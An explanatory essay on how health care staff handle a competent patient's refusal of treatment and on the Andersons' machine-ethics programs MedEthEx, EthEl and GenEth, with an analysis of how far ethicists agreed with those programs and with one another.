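# Agreement on ethical judgements in health care, and which decisions it would let machines make

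## The refusal dilemma and how agreement is measured

One question in medical ethics is what health care staff should do when a patient refuses a treatment they recommend. Ethicists, doctors and judges have answered it for many particular cases, and since about 2005 a few researchers have tried to get computer programs to answer it too. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gives a simple example. A man has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses the drug because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medication.

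Staff could accept the refusal, persist in trying to change his mind without treating him against his will, or override him and give him the antibiotic anyway. Anderson and her colleagues concluded that staff should accept, even though the man will probably die, because he has made a fully autonomous decision about his own body. Their version of the dilemma doesn't include forced treatment, so they compared accepting only with persisting. Agreeing with their answer therefore doesn't show what someone thinks about overriding.

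Agreement on one response often doesn't settle the others. Two doctors may both think it wrong to inject the man against his will, yet one would accept his refusal and the other would come back in the evening to talk again. Staff who persist may still have to choose between accepting his refusal and overriding it, because he may refuse again or refuse to discuss it, or the infection may leave no time for a second conversation.

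The philosopher Peter Murphy (2005) drew a related distinction in *Are Patients' Decisions to Refuse Treatment Binding on Health Care Professionals?*, separating three claims that people tend to treat as one when they say that staff must "respect" an autonomous refusal. The Permissibility Claim is that the patient may forgo treatment. The Anti-Paternalism Claim is that staff may not treat him. The Binding Claim is that his decision binds staff much as a contract binds the people who enter into it. Murphy rejected the Binding Claim. He argued that a patient's free choice of a dangerous treatment does not oblige doctors to provide it, because it would endanger the patient. By the same reasoning, an equally dangerous refusal should not bind them either.

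One can resist that step. A patient who demands a treatment wants staff to do something to him, while one who refuses wants them to leave his body alone. *The right to choose* (Dollman, 2016) pointed out that under UK law doctors must honour a competent adult's refusal but need not supply a treatment they consider wrong for the patient. Even if Murphy is right about the Binding Claim, it doesn't follow that staff may give the injection, because the Anti-Paternalism Claim rests on separate grounds.

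### What the law and professional codes require

English law forbids overriding an adult's refusal of treatment if the adult has decision-making capacity. In the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson held that such a patient has an absolute right to refuse, whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". He left undecided whether there is an exception when the refusal might lead to the death of a viable foetus. A doctor who treats the patient anyway commits the civil wrong of trespass to the person, and perhaps a crime.

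But Miss T received the transfusion she had refused. She was 34 weeks pregnant when she had a road accident, and within days she was in hospital with pneumonia. She had just spent time alone with her mother, a committed Jehovah's Witness, when she first said she did not want blood. Later she signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her, and a doctor's answers left her thinking there were substitutes for blood. When her condition worsened and she could no longer speak for herself, her father and boyfriend went to court. All three appeal judges found that her refusal was not valid, so the hospital could lawfully treat her.

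Under *Re T*, a refusal can fail for several reasons. The patient may have lacked capacity, or somebody else may have overborne the patient's will. The refusal may also not cover the situation that has since arisen, for instance because the patient relied on a false assumption. Lord Donaldson wrote that any remaining doubt should count in favour of preserving life. But a hospital can be held liable for overriding a valid refusal. Ten years after *Re T*, according to a case summary by the barristers' chambers 4PB (2002), an English court awarded damages against a hospital that had kept treating a ventilated patient who had capacity and had refused the treatment, although her refusal would almost certainly lead to her death.

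American guidance reaches the same result for patients with capacity. The Vermont Ethics Network's *Right to Refuse Medical Treatment* rules out overriding their refusals on ethical and legal grounds. *Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2022), an opinion in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, extends the right to refuse to any medical intervention, whether or not the patient is terminally ill. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, requires them in *Decision making and consent* (2020, updated December 2024) to respect the patient's right to decide and not to infer a lack of capacity merely because they consider a decision unwise.

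The English and Vermont rules differ when a patient lacks capacity. In England, staff act in the patient's best interests, after considering what he wants now and what he wanted before. In Vermont, the patient keeps the right to refuse in most circumstances. The Vermont Ethics Network lists two main exceptions: he gave up the right beforehand in an advance directive, or he will suffer serious and irreversible injury or death unless he gets care within 24 hours. An English doctor and a Vermont doctor would agree about the man with the infection, but could well disagree about a patient with dementia who refuses a less urgent treatment.

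The law permits doctors to persist after a refusal but does not require them to. Lord Donaldson wrote in *Re T* that if the patient still has capacity, doctors "can seek to persuade him to alter that decision". In his view, relatives and other outsiders may persuade as strongly as they like, so long as they do not overbear the patient's independence. He added that a patient who is tired, in pain or depressed will resist less well, which presumably also applies when a doctor is doing the persuading. Lord Justice Staughton observed in the same case that every decision results from some influence, including a surgeon's advice. He said that influence becomes undue when it leads the patient to depart from her own wishes to an extent that the law will not accept, and that he could offer no more precise test.

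Professional bodies set a stricter standard. Under the GMC guidance, doctors must give their reasons when they recommend a treatment, but must not "put pressure on a patient" to accept their advice. The GMC considers it may be reasonable to check whether the patient has understood if a refusal seems out of character or at odds with the patient's beliefs. The General Optical Council's *Refusing or withdrawing consent*, which covers opticians and optometrists, warns that consent may not be valid if a patient gives it only because he felt pressured. The Vermont Ethics Network allows clinicians to "respectfully persuade" a patient to reconsider. A doctor who raised the subject again and argued hard might therefore stay within *Re T* and still breach the GMC's guidance. When a doctor ought to raise the subject again, and how often a doctor may do so, remain matters of judgement. Most of the interesting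 disagreement about refusals is over these judgements, since the codes have largely settled whether a doctor may override a patient who has capacity.

### Capacity and the four principles

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment decision. Under the UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the statute for England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of four things:

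- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision, by any means

The Vermont Ethics Network also lists four abilities, but it includes appreciating one's own medical situation and its possible consequences instead of the English statute's retaining information. A patient might understand an explanation of cancer but not believe that he has it. That would count as a failure of appreciation in Vermont, while an assessor in England would presumably have to treat it as a failure to use or weigh the information.

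None of these abilities concerns what the patient decides. The man with the infection can consider his religion more important than his life and still have all of them. The law presumes that he has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and staff must take all practicable steps to help him decide before they conclude that he cannot. A finding of incapacity also applies only to one decision at one time. In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson said that a more serious decision requires a greater capacity, so a drowsy patient might have the capacity to refuse a painkiller but not a life-saving antibiotic. Whether two assessors would agree about that patient's capacity is a separate, empirical question.

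Capacity determines who decides, but not whether staff should try again. For that, ethicists usually turn to principles. The best-known set comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Its four principles are respect for autonomy (honouring the patient's own decisions), nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice (treating people as they deserve and as their rights require).

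As Anderson and colleagues explained, Beauchamp and Childress took three of the four principles from the philosopher W. D. Ross and added respect for autonomy. Like Ross's duties, the principles are prima facie, meaning each one holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a given case. In the antibiotic case, autonomy favours accepting the man's refusal. Nonmaleficence and beneficence favour persisting, because a second conversation might save his life (Anderson and colleagues count harm that staff could have prevented under nonmaleficence). Justice plays no part. The list includes no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger. Ross left that to intuition, and Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing.

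They also set a higher standard for a fully autonomous decision than the law sets for capacity. The patient must understand his medical situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment. He must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, and irrational fears or values that will probably change. Many patients with capacity don't meet this standard. Someone who refuses an operation because he can't afford it, or because of a passing fear, may still understand and weigh everything he needs to. Staff may not override his refusal, but they have a reason to persist that they lack in the antibiotic case.

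### Three things that people call agreement

Suppose researchers give a hundred doctors a set of vignettes (short written cases) and ask in each one whether to accept or persist. "The doctors agree" could then mean that different doctors gave the same answer to the same case, or that each doctor gave the same answer when asked again a month later. It could also mean that the profession as a whole gives the same answer it gave thirty years ago, even though many of the doctors from that time have retired.

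A finding of one sort is weak evidence about the other two. Two doctors can each give the same answers every time and still always disagree with each other. Totals can also hide changes of mind. If 70 of the hundred doctors would accept a certain refusal in spring and 70 would in autumn, as many as 60 may have changed their minds in between, 30 in each direction. A whole profession can also agree and later change its view. Anderson and colleagues described a recent shift from a paternalistic relationship between health care workers and patients to one that gives the patient a more active role. A survey of doctors before that shift might have found near-unanimous support for a view that their successors gave up. Here, "stability" covers both the repeated answers of one person and the lasting answer of a profession, but the two need different evidence.

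### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of whether two raters agree is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which they give the same answer. It can look impressive when there is very little behind it. Suppose that two raters judge the same 100 vignettes, that each says "accept" in 90 of them and "persist" in 10, and that their answers match in 82. Only one set of counts fits those figures:

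| | Rater B: accept | Rater B: persist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: accept | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Rater A: persist | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two people never read the vignettes and say "accept" at random nine times in ten. Both would say "accept" in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of cases and "persist" in $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so they would be expected to give matching answers by chance in 82 cases out of 100. The two real raters agreed no more often than that, and rater B picked out only one of the ten patients whose minds rater A thought staff should try to change.

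Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most agreement beyond chance that the raters could have reached:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. In the example, $\kappa = (0.82 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0$. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number. If the same two raters had matched in 98 cases, kappa would have been about 0.89. Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If each rater had said "accept" in only 50 of the 100 cases, 50 matches would be expected by chance, and the same 82 matches would give a kappa of 0.64.

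Kappa has a weakness that matters especially for refusals, because it treats the raters' shared tendency to say "accept" as luck. Both raters may say "accept" nine times in ten because both believe that patients have a right to refuse, which is a moral agreement. Raters can therefore share values and still have a kappa of zero, which means only that they picked out the same exceptions no more often than chance would predict. If both raters say "accept" to all 100 vignettes, percentage agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A study of agreement is therefore hard to interpret unless it reports both percentage agreement and kappa, along with how often each rater chose each answer.

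The same arithmetic works when one person judges the vignettes twice, with the later answers replacing the second rater's. It doesn't work for a profession over several decades, because the later survey usually reaches different people, whose answers can't be paired with the earlier ones. Researchers can then compare only the overall percentages, and only if the questions stayed the same.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. If people agree on how to answer a patient's refusal, does that show that a machine can be trusted to act on the agreed answer?

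## A program that learned when to persist after a refusal

MedEthEx, a program Anderson and colleagues described in 2006, advises health care workers when a competent adult has refused the treatment they recommended. It recommends either accepting the refusal or trying again to change the patient's mind. The researchers eventually wanted machines that would follow ethical principles themselves. They built an adviser first, partly because experts don't yet agree on every dilemma and an adviser can leave the hard cases to its user.

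An earlier program of theirs, JEREMY, did the moral arithmetic proposed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would give each person and how likely that was, and JEREMY multiplied the two and added up the results. But most ethicists reject a theory under which it can be right to kill one person to save five. The team therefore turned to prima facie duties, and in cases of refusal it used nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The new program had to learn from cases with agreed answers how to settle conflicts between these duties.

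### How the program scores a refusal

The health care worker answers questions about the case, and MedEthEx turns the answers into scores. Each action gets one score per duty, from −2 for seriously violating the duty to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. For nonmaleficence, +2 means that the action will probably prevent severe harm to the patient, and −2 means that it will probably lead to severe harm that staff could have prevented. Beneficence is scored the same way for the patient's quality of life. The two actions get opposite scores on both duties, so if trying again scores +2 because it might save the patient's life, accepting the refusal scores −2.

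Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. Trying again always scores −1. The Andersons explained in a note to *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* (2015) that they ruled out −2 because they would not force treatment on anyone, and that trying again is only a minimal violation of autonomy.

With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them:

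- The man with the infection refuses the antibiotic because of his religious beliefs. Staff should accept.
- A patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. Staff should accept, since so little is at stake.
- A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. Staff should try again.
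- A man with a large benign growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery. Other people have rejected him for years and he thinks that this is his lot in life, but his doctor believes he is depressed and that the operation could transform his life. Staff should try again.

The program then subtracts the scores for accepting from those for trying again. In the table of these differences, a positive number favours trying again and a negative number favours accepting.

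| Reason for refusal | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| False rumours | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Denial of cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

### How it learned the rule

MedEthEx learned its rule by inductive logic programming, a technique that finds a logical rule covering all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The correct examples were the four cases above. The program made four incorrect ones by swapping the actions, so that in the religious case, for instance, trying again was preferable to accepting the refusal. It started from the rule that every action is preferable to every other, which covers all the correct examples but also all the reversed ones. It then added and tightened conditions until the rule covered none of the reversed examples.

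The finished rule has four clauses. One action is preferable to the other if its differences reach all the minimums in at least one row:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | +3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | any | −2 |
| 4 | any | +3 | −2 |

A negative minimum means that the action may do worse than the alternative on that duty, but by no more than the number given. "Any" means a minimum of −4, which every action meets.

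The third clause shows how the training cases determine these numbers. It has to cover trying again with the man who denies his cancer, where the autonomy difference is −2, but not with the religious man, where it is −3, so the autonomy minimum has to be −2. A nonmaleficence minimum of +1 excludes trying again with the patient who believed the rumours, because no harm was at stake for him. It also excludes accepting the refusals of the cancer patient and the depressed man. No reversed examples remain to be excluded, so the clause needs no condition on beneficence.

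As Anderson and colleagues worded the rule, a health care worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Otherwise, the worker should accept the decision. Preventable harm therefore counts for more than a lost benefit. The team took this as support for Ross, who had ranked the duties the same way.

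The program used logic instead of giving each duty a weight and adding up the differences because, the team said, such weights couldn't express the relationships between the duties. Two of the training cases confirm this. Let $n$, $b$ and $a$ be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Getting the cancer case right requires $2n + 2b > 2a$, so $n + b > a$. Getting the religious case right requires $4n + 4b < 3a$, so $n + b < 0.75a$. No positive weights satisfy both. In the training answers, a fully autonomous refusal settles the matter however much is at stake, and a weighted sum of these scores can't reproduce that.

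### Two refusals of the same antibiotic

Suppose that the man with the infection refuses the antibiotic because he has an irrational fear of drugs. His decision is then less than fully autonomous, so accepting his refusal scores +1 on autonomy. The differences for trying again are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{autonomy:} \quad & -1 - (+1) = -2 \\
\text{nonmaleficence:} \quad & +2 - (-2) = +4 \\
\text{beneficence:} \quad & +2 - (-2) = +4
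\end{aligned}
$$

These reach every minimum in the third clause, and in the fourth as well, so the program's answer is to try again.

If he refuses because of his religion, the infection and the drug are the same, but accepting his refusal now scores +2 on autonomy. Trying again then has an autonomy difference of $-1 - (+2) = -3$, which is below the minimum of −2 in the third and fourth clauses, and it also fails the first two. Accepting has an autonomy difference of +3, which satisfies the first clause, so the program chooses to accept.

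A single point on the autonomy scale separates the two answers. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the rule's answer is always to accept it. If it isn't, the answer is to try again in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, and to accept only when no harm is at stake and the treatment would bring at most a modest improvement. In those seven combinations, the worker's opinion of the patient's autonomy decides the answer.

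The severity of the harm never changes MedEthEx's advice. Whether refusing would give the patient a bad week or kill him, the advice is to try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and to accept it if it is. The scores also don't record how many times staff have already tried, so the program can help staff decide whether to persist but not when to stop. If the frightened man keeps refusing for the same reason, the worker would enter the same scores and get the same advice each time, even after the tenth refusal.

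### Where the answers came from

After training on four cases, the program gave the answers its makers considered correct in the other fourteen. This is weaker evidence that it had found a general principle than it sounds, because most of the fourteen were easy. Twelve follow from the training cases if we assume only that when staff should accept a refusal, they should also accept it when less is at stake, and that when they should try again, they should also try again when more is at stake. The religious case had the highest possible stakes, so it settles the eight other fully autonomous refusals. The rumour case settles one more, and the cancer case three. Anderson and colleagues described this kind of reasoning as common sense.

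That leaves two cases, in which a refusal that is not fully autonomous would cause some harm or severe harm but would not reduce the patient's quality of life. To answer them, the program had to extrapolate that preventable harm alone justifies another attempt, and its answers matched those its makers would have given. The check on fourteen cases therefore tested one real, fairly plausible generalisation.

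It also didn't test whether other ethicists would give the same answers. Perhaps nearly all bioethicists would have, but nobody had asked them. The team took the correct answers, for both training and checking, from the views of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the ethicist on their own project, whose views they said reflected a general consensus. For Buchanan and Brock they cited ten pages of *Deciding for Others* (1989). Those pages don't go through the eighteen cases, so the team worked out the answers from the book's discussion of similar ones and assumed that bioethicists agreed with them. The book is also mainly about patients who can't decide for themselves, while every patient in MedEthEx is supposed to be competent.

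### Competent, but not fully autonomous

The frightened man can be competent and still fall short of full autonomy, so calling him competent doesn't contradict discounting his decision. According to *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of Stanford course notes on the book, Buchanan and Brock treated competence as a threshold that a patient either reaches or doesn't, though they set it higher for riskier decisions. In MedEthEx, autonomy above that threshold is a matter of degree.

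The cancer case is harder to defend. The patient doesn't believe that he has cancer, so he fails Vermont's test of appreciation and might well lack the capacity to refuse chemotherapy. Staff would have to assess his capacity before deciding whether to persist, and someone else might have to decide for him. Yet this is the only training case in which preventable harm counts towards trying again, and the third clause, which is based on it, covers six of the eighteen cases. If he isn't competent, the program learned what to do about harm from a case that falls outside the dilemma it was meant to address.

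The scoring also involves more moral judgement than it appears to. To choose between +1 and +2, a worker has to decide whether a fear is irrational, whether a patient's resignation comes from depression, or whether his values will probably change. Two nurses might disagree about whether a Jehovah's Witness who joined last year holds a settled belief. If one entered +2 and the other +1, the program would recommend accepting the refusal in the first case and trying again in the second. The nurses can fully agree on the rule and still disagree a good deal about patients, and a study that gives people the scores ready-made would miss that disagreement.

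### EthEl and the medication reminder

The Andersons next used the rule in EthEl, a prototype for elder care that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient ignores or refuses a reminder, EthEl has to decide whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons treated this as the same dilemma, with notifying the overseer in place of trying again, and not notifying in place of accepting the patient's refusal. Unlike MedEthEx, EthEl acts on its own answer.

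In *Robot Be Good* (2010), Anderson and Anderson described how they programmed the rule into Nao, a humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring the medicine and e-mail the overseer. The overseer tells the robot when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, and the most good it could do and how long that good would take to be lost. The robot uses this information to calculate how the scores change over time. It reminds the patient when doing so becomes preferable to not reminding them, and notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit, so it never sends the e-mail if the medicine would only make the patient slightly more comfortable.

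None of those five pieces of information concerns why the patient refuses. The Andersons assumed an adult, competent patient, and in *Robot Be Good*, where a robot acts on the rule, they restated it without its most important condition, the one about full autonomy. The restated rule is that the robot should challenge a decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Under this version, the robot would notify the overseer about the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds, whereas MedEthEx would advise staff to accept his refusal.

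One can defend the change by arguing that a doctor can judge whether a belief is settled and a robot can't, so the robot should report a dangerous refusal and let the doctor look into it. I think that is a sensible design, but it means that notifying the doctor isn't really equivalent to trying again. A nurse who tries again talks to the patient and may find out what he is afraid of. The robot e-mails a third party about the refusal, perhaps against the patient's wishes, and what happens next depends on the doctor.

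The Andersons' later work also treats the two differently. For a newer robot, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives notifying an autonomy score of −2 and warning the patient a score of −1. If trying again had scored −2 in MedEthEx, the autonomy difference would have been −3 or −4 in every case, no clause would have covered that difference, and the program would never have advised anyone to persist. The rule can be applied to another dilemma only if the scores keep the same meaning.

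### Hooker and Kim's objections

Hooker and Kim made the most detailed criticism of this work in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, a paper for the 2018 AIES conference on AI and ethics. They objected that the method relies on moral intuition and treats autonomy inadequately.

They argued that intuitions aren't arguments, and experiments have found that morally irrelevant features of a situation can sway intuitions. They added that professional ethicists' intuitions are not much better than anyone else's, but their evidence for this is weak. As they acknowledged in a footnote, the review they cited examined whether ethicists behave in line with their own beliefs, and someone can judge other people's cases well and still behave badly.

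They also objected that the method offers no guidance when ethicists disagree. In *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons had written that machines "should not be allowed to make autonomous decisions at all" in such situations. Hooker and Kim replied that a machine may be unable to avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. EthEl, for example, can leave a decision to a human only by notifying the overseer. If ethicists disagreed about whether it should do so after a certain refusal, it would take one of the disputed actions whether it notified the overseer or stayed silent. MedEthEx doesn't have this problem because a human already makes the decision.

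Hooker and Kim objected to how the system scores autonomy. In their example, a company could please its 10,000 stockholders by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. If each stockholder's gain counts as one point of beneficence, they said, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this, but −2 would be enough if there were only one stockholder. They saw no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

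The Andersons' best reply is that their rule doesn't add scores across duties. Under its first clause, a fully autonomous refusal prevails however much harm or benefit is on the other side, so no score of −10,001 is necessary. A similar clause could protect the manager against any number of stockholders. This answers the objection to the arithmetic but not the whole complaint, because the program would learn such a clause only if ethicists first labelled framing the manager as wrong. Its protection of autonomy comes entirely from their verdicts, and it has no account of autonomy that it could use to detect a mistaken verdict.

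In Hooker and Kim's account, a person acts for reasons, so every action has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which they called an action plan. Someone violates another person's autonomy by interfering with their plan, for instance through coercion or injury. If you plan to cross the road when no cars are coming and I pull you back from an empty road, I violate your autonomy. If I pull you out of the way of a car you hadn't seen, I don't, because you planned to cross only when no cars were coming.

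On this account, notifying the overseer doesn't violate the patient's autonomy at all. He may prefer that the doctor not find out, but that preference isn't an action plan. Notification could become a violation if the institution withdrew privileges from patients who refuse their medicine, unless they had given informed consent to that arrangement. Hooker and Kim looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a reason to think otherwise and found only the authors' expert opinion.

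Hooker and Kim's principles seem to reverse one of the Andersons' answers. When a patient declines a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, the Andersons say the robot should not notify. Hooker and Kim assumed that notifying would do more good overall and would violate neither autonomy nor their other main principle, that an agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone acts on them. They also require an agent to choose the most beneficial action that passes those two tests, so the robot should presumably notify. This is some evidence against the assumed consensus, at least when the choice is whether to notify rather than whether to try again.

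Their account has trouble with persistence. A doctor who returns every hour to argue with a patient doesn't injure him, and may not coerce him or stop him from thinking. By their definition she would then respect his autonomy, yet under the GMC's guidance she may be putting pressure on him. To object to her, we need a notion of autonomy that a doctor can violate by wearing a patient down as well as by stopping him. The Andersons at least take some account of this by scoring trying again at −1.

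The Andersons also have a reasonable answer on intuition. Hooker and Kim call it "obvious" that pulling someone back from an empty road violates his autonomy, so they too expect readers to recognise a clear case. The Andersons stated their rule openly and invited others to look for cases in which it gives the wrong answer, which is about as much as one can ask of any ethical principle. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) added that they believe people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Their defence depends on this belief, because the method has nothing reliable to learn from if ethicists don't agree on the cases. The team assumed that agreement in 2006 and put cases to a panel of ethicists only with a successor program, GenEth.

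## How often ethicists agreed with programs, and with one another

GenEth, the Andersons' successor to MedEthEx, can learn a principle for any choice between two actions, whether in a hospital or in a car. It starts with no duties or scoring scales, whereas the team had fixed three duties and their scales in advance for MedEthEx. An ethicist describes a case, picks the better action, and names and scores the features that matter, such as harm or benefit. The program turns each feature into a duty to increase or reduce it, then searches for a principle much as MedEthEx did.

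*GENETH*, an earlier workshop paper by Anderson and Anderson, takes the program through a few medication-reminder cases. In the first, a patient refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it, so the robot should notify the overseer, and the program infers a duty to minimise harm. In the second, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, so the robot should not notify. The program proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and when the program prompts for another feature that favours not notifying, the ethicist adds respect for autonomy. In the third case, the medicine would clear up debilitating symptoms and the robot should notify, but the case has the same scores as the second. GenEth reports a contradiction, which the ethicist removes by widening the benefit scale from one point to two.

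The resulting rule gave the same answers about reminders as the Andersons' earlier one. But a rule built this way will always fit its training cases, because the ethicist can add a feature or a finer scale whenever two cases clash. Its fit therefore doesn't show whether other ethicists would give the same answers.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, ran their Ethical Turing Test with five ethicists. The test counts how often ethicists choose the same action as the program. The program passes if "a significant number" of the answers match, though they set no pass mark. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) still includes the test in a short review of formal evaluations of ethical machines.

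The test had 28 dilemmas in four domains:

- medication reminding
- treatment reconsideration, which is MedEthEx's choice between accepting a refusal and trying again
- search and rescue
- assisted driving, where the car may take over from the driver

Each ethicist answered all 28, which makes 140 answers, and 123 of them (88%) matched the program's.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 dilemmas. Anderson and Anderson expected this for the training cases and found it reassuring for the others. It is weak evidence about ethicists in general, because this person had worked with the team on the principles under test. The four outside ethicists agreed with the program on 25, 25, 24 and 21 dilemmas, or 95 of 112 answers (85%).

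About 60% of the questions were training cases, which were still a fair test of whether people outside the team accepted the answers the program had learned from. The other 11 questions tested whether the rule gave acceptable answers to new cases, though some of these were close to training cases. In one training case, a driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle so close behind that it will hit him. One of the new questions has the same driver braking for the same bale, but with no vehicle behind him.

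Another new question was about a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit. If mild speeding counts as a one-point violation, the rule printed in the paper has the car take control. An ethicist might well object to that.

The overall percentage also depends on which dilemmas the team chose. The scenarios that GenEth's ethicists judged were "manually generated", according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). The ethicists would probably have matched the program more often if the team had included more clear cases, such as the one in which a driver is about to hit a pedestrian and hasn't braked, and less often if it had included more borderline ones. So one can't read the 88% as the rate at which ethicists would agree with such a program about patients on a real ward.

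Anderson and Anderson thought they could improve the result by rewording the questions to point out the ethical features more clearly. That might well work, but partly because the new wording would tell the ethicists how to read each case, which is help that nurses on a ward won't have.

### Six hidden ties

Anderson and Anderson report that all five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and that a majority agreed with it on each of the other 11. They took this as a consensus among these ethicists on all 28.

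Their own figures show how thin some of those majorities were. There were 17 dissenting answers, all on the 11 disputed dilemmas, and with five ethicists a minority is one or two people. Let $x$ be the number of dilemmas with one dissenter and $y$ the number with two:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x + y &= 11 \\
x + 2y &= 17
\end{aligned}
$$

So $y = 6$ and $x = 5$. Because the project's ethicist never dissented, both dissenters on six dilemmas were outsiders, and the four outside ethicists split 2–2. The table compares the outside ethicists' answers with what four people tossing coins would produce on average.

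| Split among the four outsiders | Dilemmas | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 3–1 | 5 | 14 |
| 2–2 | 6 | 10.5 |

On the six tied dilemmas, a majority agreed with the program only because the project's own ethicist did. Among the outside ethicists alone, a majority agreed with it on 22 of the 28 dilemmas. A majority is also a weak standard for consensus, since five people choosing between two actions will always produce one. If consensus means that nearly everyone gives the same answer, the ethicists reached it on the 17 unanimous dilemmas, and perhaps on the five with a single dissenter.

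The outsiders still agreed far more often than they would have by chance, and whenever most of them favoured one action, the program had chosen it too. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, argued that ethics looks more divided than it is because people discuss difficult issues rather than resolved ones. The 17 dilemmas with unanimous answers give that argument some support, but they don't support a claim of consensus on all 28.

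### How well could any program have done?

The same counts show how often the outsiders agreed with one another. Four people form six pairs. If each dilemma offered two actions, all six pairs agree when the split is 4–0, three agree when it is 3–1, and two agree when it is 2–2:

$$\frac{17 \times 6 + 5 \times 3 + 6 \times 2}{28 \times 6} = \frac{129}{168} \approx 77\%$$

One of the outside ethicists taking the Ethical Turing Test, with the other three as markers, would therefore have scored 77% on average. The program scored 85% with the same people. The higher score doesn't make it a better judge, because its answers were never in the minority, and answers that always follow the majority will match individuals at least as often as those individuals match one another.

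No program could have scored higher. A program can match at most three answers on a dilemma that splits the outsiders 3–1, and at most two on a 2–2 split. The best possible score is therefore $17 \times 4 + 5 \times 3 + 6 \times 2 = 95$, which GenEth's principles achieved. With the project's ethicist included, the best possible score is 123, which the principles also achieved. The missing 12% was entirely disagreement among the ethicists, so the test measures their agreement with one another at least as much as it measures the program. Rewording the questions could raise the score only if it led some of the ethicists to change their answers.

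Agreement looks weaker when measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, than it does in the percentages. If each outsider chose each of the two actions half the time, they would agree by chance in 50% of comparisons, and 77% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.54. If they all chose the same action 70% of the time, kappa would be about 0.45. Both values indicate moderate agreement beyond chance, even though the outsiders were professional ethicists who read identical short descriptions.

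It would help to know why the ethicists disagreed, but the paper gives no reasons for any of the dissents. Anderson and Anderson wrote that GenEth can show whether a disagreement is about which features are present, how strongly they are present, or how much weight they carry. The six ties would have been a good place to try this. Two ethicists might both accept the rule about refusals and still disagree about whether a frightened patient's decision is fully autonomous. Or they might agree about the patient but disagree about whether a small preventable harm is a reason to raise the subject again. More facts about the patient could settle the first dispute, but probably not the second.

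Treatment reconsideration was the most contested of the four domains. Anderson and Anderson attributed this to its ethical sensitivity and added that people would be less likely to use an autonomous system in that domain. The finding rests on few questions, since assisted driving accounted for eight of the 28 and the other three domains shared 20. Only four outsiders answered the questions, and one of them gave seven of the 17 dissenting answers, so another panel might have ranked the domains differently.

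If the ranking is right, though, it is odd that medication reminding was less contested, because those patients refuse treatment too, and the Andersons had treated the two dilemmas as the same. One possible explanation is that the reminder cases state what will happen if the patient misses the dose and don't say why the patient refuses, so the ethicists don't have to judge how autonomous the refusal is. Notifying an overseer also leaves the next decision to a doctor, so an ethicist can favour it without deciding whether anyone should press the patient further.

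### METHAD, a program for many clinical dilemmas

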